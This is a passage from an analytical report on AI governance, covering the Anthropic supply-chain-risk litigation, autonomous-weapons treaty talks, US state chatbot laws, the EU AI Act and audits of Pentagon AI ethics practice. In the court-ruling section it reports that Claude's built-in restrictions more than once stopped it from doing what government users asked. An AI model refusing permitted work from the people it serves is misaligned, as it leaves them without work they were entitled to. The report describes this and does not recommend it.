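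The D.C. Circuit took a position closer to his. In April it declined to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want judges managing how the department obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September, Rao joined Judge Gregory Katsas in a 2-1 ruling for the government.

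The majority read the 2018 law to cover the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. No bad motive is necessary, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas accepted Anthropic's point about deployed models but did not think it solved the problem, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority thought it was for the president and the secretary to balance the competing risks.

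The point about new versions is the best technical argument for the designation. Tests can reveal that a model refuses a task the testers try, but they may miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Yet every developer shapes its models through training, so the argument applies equally to the suppliers that replaced Anthropic. A department might therefore want several suppliers and better tests, but the argument does not show that Anthropic was more dangerous than the others.

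Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson made a related objection in her dissent. Because the law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. A contractor that openly enforces a restriction in its contract is neither subversive nor deceptive. She warned that, on the majority's reading, the next supplier must agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, also criticises the ruling for creating uncertainty for contractors.

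The two courts can disagree about the label because they applied different definitions, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. Their findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's public stance was a substantial motive. The D.C. majority found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

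On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility. The company also says that the secretary did not give the advance notice Congress required, that an American company received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations, and that the majority ignored the department's own statements about its motives. The Pentagon declined to comment on pending litigation. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November.

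Even if Anthropic won completely, suppliers would not gain a right to keep their limits in government contracts. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI vendor, and the "any lawful use" policy doesn't depend on the supply-chain label. The courts will decide how harshly the government can treat a company that refuses its terms.

### The terms that other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that many of the department's other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was criticising a direct rival on the day his company lost the customer, so his description is weak evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to.

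A safety layer could be a stronger control than Anthropic's usage policy if it is software that blocks certain requests, but it matters who runs it. If OpenAI could use it to block a lawful request without the government's approval, the layer would seem to breach NSPM-11, which came three months later. If the department can switch it off, the layer is another internal rule. Annett and Giordano write in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that the department also planned to put Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, on classified and unclassified networks.

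Competition weakens any limit that only one supplier imposes. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of some uses, but it could not stop the department from trying another model for the same job. A common limit among the leading companies would be harder to avoid, and the idea has some support among their staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. But an agreement between a few companies on what the military may do would strengthen the administration's complaint that nobody elected the companies.

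### Who decides what is lawful

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, former officials Nguyen and Horowitz assess NSPM-11 more favourably than the administration's harshest critics do. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, sees more continuity with the Biden policy than the White House admits. He supports the memo's emphasis on human responsibility through the chain of command, which experts in both parties have long recommended, but questions whether this White House will accept the checks that make such responsibility real. He also asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. That question has some force because officials were discussing the Mythos model with Anthropic in April, weeks after calling the company an unacceptable risk.

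In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. That is a fair criticism of the accountability pillar, which mostly restates existing duties, but it is less fair to the memorandum as a whole, because the White House also ordered common testing methods and an AI test range. Those measures could show whether a system works as intended, but not whether the government should use it that way.

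Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, separates two questions that were conflated in the Anthropic dispute: who controls a deployed system, and who decides what the government may lawfully do with it. NSPM-11 gives the government control of the system but leaves the second question open. Nguyen wants Congress to decide, and suggests putting the revised weapons rules and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into statute. This would answer both the administration's objection to unelected executives and the critics' objection to a department that interprets its own limits. But a statute that only prohibited "unlawful" surveillance would be circular. To settle the dispute over Claude, Congress would have to specify whether an agency may use a model to search records it is already allowed to buy.

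## The case for binding law and outright bans

Vinh Nguyen wants Congress to settle the dispute over Claude. Many campaigners, lawyers and health professionals likewise want lawmakers to set the rules for any AI that can kill. They argue that voluntary principles put those who follow them at a disadvantage. A chatbot company that ends a lonely teenager's session after an hour loses that time to a rival, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. A legal duty applies to the rival too. It also lets a court or regulator rule on a case and hold someone liable, which provides the outside check that critics of AI principles found missing.

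Some supporters of binding law also want outright bans. Under a legal duty, a commander under fire or a company short of money may still have to judge each time whether the conditions for using a system are met. A ban takes that judgement away from them, but it also forbids uses that would have gone well.

### The weapons the Red Cross would prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, makes a detailed version of the argument for weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) starts from how these weapons work. After a person activates one, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when or where. But the law requires people to judge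 whether each attack is lawful, so a commander can comply only by assessing in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active.

Limits on time and area make that assessment possible. Suppose civilian vehicles enter a region at a rate of one per 10 square kilometres per hour, and a weapon mistakes 2% of them for targets. If it is active over one square kilometre for ten minutes, it will wrongly target an average of one vehicle per 3,000 missions. With the same recognition software, a weapon active over 100 square kilometres for six hours will encounter about 60 civilian vehicles and target 1.2 of them on average.

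ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon:

- unpredictable weapons, whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, such as one that goes on learning after activation;
- weapons designed or used to target people directly.

The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons by type of target and by duration, area and scale of use, and would allow them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene in time and switch it off. These restrictions would make bounded autonomy a legal requirement. They would change little for most armed forces today, because the ICRC finds that they typically use such weapons under supervision and away from civilians, against missiles, radars and warships. Mines are the main exception. The treaty is meant to prevent a drift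 away from that practice.

The ban on targeting people is the most contested part. A soldier who is fighting one minute may be wounded or surrendering the next, and the ICRC doubts that a target profile can account for such changes. This technical objection could weaken as models improve. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to losing human judgement over life and death, and greater accuracy would not resolve that objection. The United States accepts neither reason as grounds for a ban and instead requires a senior review for most weapons of this kind.

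The ICRC's analysis, like the Pentagon's directive, does not cover decision-support systems. Even if states adopted the ICRC's proposals in full, a program could still produce a list of people to strike as long as an officer approved each name.

### From voluntary declarations to the Geneva talks

Governments have so far preferred declarations to binding law. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. The first summit produced a call to action and the second, in Seoul in 2024, a "blueprint for action", neither of which is binding. The United States used the Hague meeting to present its own declaration of best practices. According to Breaking Defense (2023), American officials feared that a treaty would hold back useful technology in the countries that obeyed it and would fail to address the dangers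 of military algorithms outside weapons. The second objection is a good one, since a declaration can cover software that proposes targets, which the treaty proposals leave out. But support has weakened even for voluntary texts. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

The talks on binding rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so one state can block them. On 4 September 2026 an expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", a phrase used at a UN (2026) preparatory meeting to describe the chair's work. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal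 Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had welcomed the draft's structure, which combined prohibitions with regulations, much as the ICRC proposes.

States then had to decide at a review conference in November whether to negotiate a treaty. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against. That count includes countries outside the convention. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the main proposals. The conference chair proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol. Britain, France and Germany would have left the legal status open, and the United States wanted five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement.

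The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) identifies three arguments that American delegates repeat:

1. Existing law already demands human judgement in telling fighters from civilians, weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and taking precautions.
2. Fixed standards of control would handicap a force whose enemies ignore them.
3. Commanders, operators and those who approve a weapon stay accountable for it in any case.

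In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The ICRC agrees with much of the first American argument and holds that current law already prohibits some autonomous weapons. It says states still need a treaty because developers and commanders must know the limits beforehand, and because practice will otherwise erode those limits. This is convincing for the restrictions on time and area, since an engineer cannot work out from the word "precautions" alone whether a drone may hunt for ten minutes or six hours. The second American argument is harder to answer and depends on whether the states that matter would join.

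Russia had resisted binding rules for years but did not set out a public position before the conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a draft-by-draft account of what followed, though Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". Supporters of the protocol first settled for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", then for one whose legal force was left open. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text still included a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both were gone.

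On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, which could be a binding protocol, a political declaration or a mixture. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than campaigners suggest, because under the consensus rule Russia or the United States could also have refused the final text of a negotiated treaty. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" is more serious, because it leaves the experts with two years and no agreement on what the instrument should do.

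### Whether a weapons treaty would hold

Supporters could now negotiate elsewhere, as other states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty would not need the consent of Russia or the United States, but it would not bind them without it. Neither has joined the mine ban, and ThePrint notes that European countries have recently withdrawn from it over threats from Russia. Those withdrawals support the American argument about enemies who ignore the rules, since a government under threat may leave a treaty just when the treaty would begin to constrain it.

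A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify than a ban on mines. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look identical to one that doesn't. An army could change one into the other with a software update the day after the inspection. The inspector would need access to the code and some assurance that the army would run the same code in war, which few states would give a rival.

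ICRC cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which has no inspectors, as one of the most effective humanitarian bans. The comparison makes the case for a treaty look stronger than it is, because armies had little need for blinding lasers, whereas autonomy lets a drone keep attacking after the enemy has jammed its radio link. Still, violations of some of ICRC's proposed limits would leave evidence. Investigators could check a captured weapon for a target profile of a human body, and could use wreckage to work out how far from any warship or radar a weapon had struck. A treaty would also give national courts and export officials a rule to apply to manufacturers. Some violations would be detected afterwards, but a government could not be sure that its enemy was complying.

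### Three kinds of American chatbot law

American states have moved faster on chatbots than diplomats have on weapons. Their laws fall into three kinds: bans on AI therapy, duties on "companion" chatbots that keep up a relationship with the user, and rules that mainly require disclosure. The table gives an early example of each kind, except for companion laws, where it includes both New York's and California's.

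| Law | What triggers it | Main duty | Maximum or minimum penalty | Who can act | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0054 (ban) | Offering therapy to the public, or using AI in licensed practice | Only licensed people may conduct therapy | Up to $10,000 per violation | State licensing department | August 2025 |
| New York, Article 47 (companion) | Operating an AI companion | Detect suicidal statements and refer the user; give regular notice that it is not human | Up to $15,000 a day | Attorney general | 5 November 2025 |
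| California, SB 243 (companion) | Operating a companion chatbot platform | Maintain and publish a suicide protocol; disclose; protect known minors | At least $1,000 per violation in damages | Any person injured by a violation | 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 |
| Utah, HB 452 (disclosure) | Supplying a mental-health chatbot | Say that it is AI before first use, after a week's absence and whenever asked | Up to $2,500 per violation | State consumer-protection division | May 2025 |

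Published totals depend on which kind of law is counted. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve companion laws and at least eight others aimed only at mental-health bots. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists seven. Ruder's list leaves out Utah and Delaware, which are among the eight, and includes Colorado, which Tobey and colleagues place with the companion laws. Utah's law regulates mental-health chatbots without banning them, so a company may sell a therapy bot if it makes the required disclosures and follows the law's rules on data and advertising.

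#### What the Illinois ban prohibits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes sessions. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or produce treatment plans that nobody reviews.

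Therapists also may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states". On a plain reading, this forbids them from using a classifier that looks for signs of suicide risk, one of the main safeguards clinicians have proposed. The legislature presumably meant to stop AI from diagnosing people, but the wording makes no exception for safety.

The act allows a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation but doesn't define "violation." The department sets the penalty after a hearing, according to the degree of harm. If it treated each of 5,000 users as a separate violation, the maximum would be $50 million. If it treated the whole product as one violation, the maximum would be $10,000, which a large company could accept as a business expense. Patients cannot sue under the act.

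#### What the companion laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars a companion chatbot from talking to users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The only step it specifies is a notice referring the user to a crisis service, so showing a telephone number may be enough. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires a similar referral and "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal statements.

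From July 2027, Californian operators must report how many referrals they issued. This figure will be a poor measure of safety. In the earlier example of a million weekly users, the middle threshold would produce 11,335 referrals and miss 150 people at risk, but the operator would report only the referrals. To find out whether detectors work, a state would have to ask for tests in which the right answer is known.

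California requires a notice that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. *N.Y. General Business § 1702* requires a notice for every user at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that. California also requires a reminder every three hours, but only for users whom the operator "knows" to be minors, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. Colorado and Georgia avoid this problem by requiring commercially reasonable methods of estimating age, though Georgia does so only where it is proportionate to the risk of sexual content.

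Later laws have added clinical detail. All twelve laws require a crisis protocol, and those of Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps for people who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon requires the operator to use "clinical best practices" when deciding how to help someone who still expresses suicidal thoughts after receiving a hotline number. Connecticut comes closer to a ban by prohibiting companies from offering minors a companion bot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions. This makes a company responsible for what its bot could do as well as for its efforts to prevent harm. The laws of Hawaii, New York and California are already in force, and Tobey and colleagues expect the other nine to take effect in 2027.

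*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a package of child-protection bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions. These session limits are a stronger control than the three-hour reminder in the state's earlier law, SB 243.

### Definitions and the companies that help write them

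A law on companion chatbots is of limited use if it doesn't cover the most popular chatbots. SB 243 covers systems that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. It exempts a bot used "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. A general assistant that remembers earlier conversations and comforts its users seems to meet the definition, and people clearly use ChatGPT for more than productivity. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns of continuing uncertainty over general-purpose products, and no court has settled the question.

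Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use a broader test, whether the bot "simulates human conversation and interaction". That wording clearly describes a general assistant, so how much each law covers depends on its exemptions for business uses and other narrow functions.

The Illinois ban has a different loophole. It defines therapy to include any service that aims to "improve" mental health, which could cover a lot of software, but it exempts public self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". A company can therefore continue much as before if it calls its product a wellness guide, while the ban is strictest on companies that are open about what their products do. Device regulation also gives companies an incentive to claim less for their products.

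*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws — while pushing for loopholes* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology firms are trying to write state safety rules in ways that exempt some of their key products. Legislators have reasons to consult these firms, because a part-time legislator is unlikely to know which safeguards an engineer can build. The risk of loopholes is greatest in definitions and exemptions, where adding the word "only" can exclude millions of users from a law without changing the duties its sponsors announce. Lobbying also weakens the claim that law avoids the faults of voluntary principles, since a company that would have written a vague principle can help write a narrow statute. Still, the statute is public, and the next legislature can amend it without the company's consent.

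### People with no other care

The most serious objection to the therapy bans is that they may take help away from people who have no other. Illinois appears to prohibit even a supervised service such as Unpacked, because the software talks to patients therapeutically, and the act makes no exception for clinical trials or FDA-authorised products. A patient who cannot use such a service can still lawfully describe the same symptoms to a general assistant, with nobody supervising.

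Slingshot AI closed its support app, Ash, to users in Illinois after the ban, so some people did lose access. How much they lost is less clear because, as the American Psychiatric Association told the FDA, good evidence on such apps is lacking. A bad therapy bot may also delay a visit to a doctor. Supporters of the ban can fairly say that a state doesn't let unlicensed people practise therapy merely because licensed therapists are scarce.

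That reply justifies banning unproven products, but not continuing to ban a product that has passed good trials. A better statute would allow supervised trials, exempt products that a health regulator has approved, and let therapists use tools that detect suicide risk. Such a law would resemble the rules for medicines, which prohibit sale until the maker has shown that the product works.

### The EU AI Act

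The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes two of the most common principles, traceability and human oversight, legally binding for "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that others can identify risks and monitor how the systems run. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

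Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they must stay aware of automation bias. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An inspector can check for a stop button and a training record, but it is much harder to check whether trained people who are aware of automation bias still give in to it.

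National authorities enforce these duties. A breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI that is placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever supplies it. The act may therefore require logs and trained overseers for a recognition model that police use to identify suspects, but not for a similar model that an army uses to propose targets. EU governments remain bound by the law of armed conflict and any commitments they have made through NATO, but the act adds nothing to those obligations.

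In mental health, therapy software is high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. A general assistant used for comfort usually doesn't qualify. Its maker must still tell users that they are dealing with AI, a duty that has applied since 2 August 2026. The maker also must not exploit the vulnerabilities of groups such as children in ways that cause significant harm.

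The high-risk duties were also due to start on that date. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the Parliament and member states provisionally agreed to delay the start until 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The strongest binding rules on logs and oversight have therefore not yet taken effect, and the therapy software they would cover is in the later group.

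### Enforcement so far

No fine under the Illinois ban, and no judgment under New York's or California's AI companion law, appears to have become public by early December 2026. IDFPR (2025), the Illinois licensing department, announced when the ban began that it would have authority to investigate all suspected violations, but someone has to notice a violation first, and the conversations take place in private. California's SB 243 lets an injured user sue without waiting for an official, but the user must show that a breach of the statute caused the injury. If a chatbot displayed the hotline number and then gave terrible advice, the family might have to rely on ordinary negligence law, which SB 243 leaves intact.

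The short record doesn't show that the laws are ineffective. Most are under two years old, nine of the companion laws have yet to start, and Ash's withdrawal from Illinois suggests that a company may obey before anyone fines it. Federal opposition could still prevent states from building a longer record. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a December 2025 executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they burden interstate commerce or free speech. The order also threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous rules. It cannot repeal a state law, but a company facing its first large penalty could make the same constitutional arguments in its defence.

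## Whether organisations act on the principles they adopt

Most chatbot laws are too new to have a record, but the Defense Department adopted its AI principles almost seven years ago, which is long enough to check what its staff have done to apply them. The best evidence comes from government auditors, who can question officials and read internal documents. Researchers who study companies mostly have to rely on what firms publish and what employees tell them.

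### Ten Pentagon projects

GAO's October 2026 report reviewed Responsible AI, the department's programme for applying its principles. GAO surveyed ten of the department's components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, and three agencies that deal with intelligence, mapping and weapons of mass destruction. Each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included tools for recognising targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

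The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The table gives the main results.

| Subject | Result among the ten |
|---|---|
| Requirements aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | Four said their project had none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
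| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some; four had not |
| Steps to apply the governance tenet | All ten had taken at least one |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

The first result is the most damaging, because a team needs requirements before it can build controls, and the department had introduced the tenets four years earlier. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some projects were at an early stage. This is only a partial excuse, since teams should write their requirements early in a project. Some teams may have had useful requirements, such as a minimum accuracy, but not connected them with the tenets.

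Three respondents, answering for their projects, did not know whether anyone had planned monitoring. Someone may have, but if the respondents did not know who would watch the outputs, the operators may not know either. Six respondents had identified risks, as the programme asks. The other four answers are harder to interpret, since a team may have found no risks either because its system is harmless or because it did not look.

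The favourable results are real but concern an early stage of the work. NPR reports that most respondents had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the six tenets. A component could count as starting to set up an oversight body if its guidance provided for one, even if that body had never changed a design or delayed a launch. Respondents also had some reason to present their own projects favourably, so their admissions are more credible than their claims of progress.

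GAO warned that the sample cannot show how common these problems are across the department. Even if it had picked the ten projects at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Officials thought the department probably had more uses of AI than the 378 it had counted.

Czyz also attributed the uneven results to the tenets coming from a memo, "not a department instruction", though the department has signalled that its staff should follow them. In contrast, Directive 3000.09 requires weapon developers to carry out realistic tests.

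### Unfinished work and empty posts

The department's central programme, the Pathway, has also fallen behind. The department's own records from April 2026 listed 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort as incomplete, nearly four years after it was published. This count gives every task equal weight, although some are easier than others. Designating or hiring people to lead Responsible AI work, one of the first tasks the components completed, is easier than making a targeting system auditable.

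A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts in the Chief Digital and AI Office, including one for an AI ethicist, but the office had filled three by February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the office is "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" while it restructures. That leaves one person for every 126 of the 378 known uses of AI. The components have their own staff, so the central team does not have to examine every project, but respondents told GAO that they needed better access to people who know the guidelines.

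The components are supposed to share what they learn through the Responsible AI Working Council, which the department created in 2021. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management. Both tasks seem close to the council's purpose, which suggests that a small staff had to choose between writing guidance and helping people use it.

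Officials from four components described problems that collaboration could have eased while the council was not meeting. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work on the Pathway. The Air Force, which was building its own oversight system, found it hard to learn what other components were doing. The council has resumed meeting, but it could lapse again because it still has no charter setting out its responsibilities and how often it must meet.

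Some of the guidance is also hard to use where the military most needs it. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were unavailable in the classified environment. The Air Force reported that suppliers disclose too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models.

In February 2022 the US deputy secretary of defense asked for a directive, due by 1 June 2022, defining the powers of the new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. It was still a draft in June 2024, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's 2024 evaluation of the effectiveness of the office's governance of AI. Officials blamed the coordination required and a shortage of staff to publish policy. They also told the inspectors that the missing policy had caused confusion about what the office was responsible for.

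The inspectors were examining AI strategy in general, not ethics, so their findings are a useful comparison. The department's plan for carrying out its 2023 AI adoption strategy was also late, even though its leaders badly wanted faster adoption. The unfinished work on Responsible AI may therefore result from a slow bureaucracy rather than hostility to the principles.

Authority is a separate problem from staff numbers. Until August 2025 the AI office reported to the deputy secretary, an arrangement intended to produce an "empowered" office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. The department then made it report to the under secretary for research and engineering, and some analysts warned that it would lose influence. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, argued the opposite in Federal News Network's *AI & Data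 Exchange 2026* (2026), saying that it could now move "much more quickly" and concentrate on delivering AI. He may be right about delivery, but six months after the move, seven of the ten Responsible AI posts were still empty.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, though the report had come out only eight days earlier. Its response to older recommendations gives more reason to doubt that it will follow through. GAO had earlier told the department to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department replied in August 2024 that it would label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but needed more money to finish. GAO still listed its earlier workforce recommendations as open in May 2026.

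### Codes and developers' choices

GAO had no comparison group of projects without principles, so it could not measure what the principles contributed. An experiment can measure this on a small scale. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports the one that Munn and Hagendorff cite. Its participants, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, imagined joining a company as a lead developer and chose what to do in 11 dilemmas, on matters such as collecting users' data or reporting a problem.

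The researchers told about half the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and showed them a short version of the code. They told the rest only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

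This experiment is weaker evidence against principles than critics suggest. Both groups heard that the company cared about ethics, so it tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a one-line statement. It was also small, with about 50 professionals in each group. A comparison on one dilemma would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points between the groups, and could easily miss a difference of ten. McNamara and colleagues also cite six studies in other fields that found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, and two that found no effect.

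Knowing about a relevant news story seemed to influence students more than the code did. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. None of the nineteen students who recognised the case would have built the cheating software, while students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to. The researchers had not assigned this knowledge at random, so students who follow such news may already be more cautious. But the result fits the idea that people respond better to a concrete example of harm than to a general rule.

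### What companies did after signing

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator it had met, according to its own public documents up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

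The average score was 53%, with OpenAI the highest at 83% and Apple the lowest at 13%. Palantir and Scale AI each scored 37%. All 16 companies had reported what their models can do, which also helps to sell them. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for giving their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. The average score for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

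Some of these figures overstate how well the companies did. Fourteen companies earned full marks on watermarking images and audio, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Without the four watermarking indicators, the average falls to about 47%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if a company's other conduct conflicted with it. OpenAI, for instance, earned the point for protecting children but had to announce further safeguards for teenagers the following year.

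Other numbers are an unfair measure of the companies. They had promised to take these steps, but for the most part they had not promised to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some commitments also made little sense for signatories that mostly use other firms' models.

The scores therefore show what companies disclosed, not whether signing changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. But both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect the first seven already worked in line with the commitments. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 and from similar companies that never signed.

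### A more professional but underfunded field

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work inside companies. The studies were published between 2019 and August 2025. Most relied on interviews, and only two included controlled experiments.

Practice has become more formal. In the early studies, fairness testing often depended on one determined employee or followed a public embarrassment. Studies since 2023 describe established test procedures, specialist jobs and internal audits, and some companies now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

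Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give this work a lower priority than building and releasing AI, and the complaint is as common in recent papers as in early ones. Both findings can be true, because a company can write a procedure and hire someone to run it, but give that person only two days before a launch to test for bias. Studies of finance, recruitment and health care found firms that formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the skills to do it.

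Deng and colleagues count papers rather than companies. The people interviewed often work on responsible AI themselves, so they know first-hand how little support they get, but they also have an interest in asking for more.

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), a close study of one start-up, suggests which duties staff are likely to neglect. The firm had about ten people in development and related roles, and Jarvers was both its AI governance officer and a researcher on the study. The firm already held a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but its developers did not automatically know what the EU AI Act would require of a product. In a workshop, the developers went through 14 requirements drawn from the act.

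The developers gave priority to requirements that would help users or make their own work easier, and saw requirements meant for verification as box-ticking. The evidence comes from a single company, none of whose products counted as high-risk under the act. But the pattern is plausible, and it is bad for auditability, because a log for outside inspectors creates work for developers and mainly benefits other people. If staff adopt only the controls they find useful, the records needed to investigate a wrongful strike or a suicide may be among the last controls they build.

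### What made practice change

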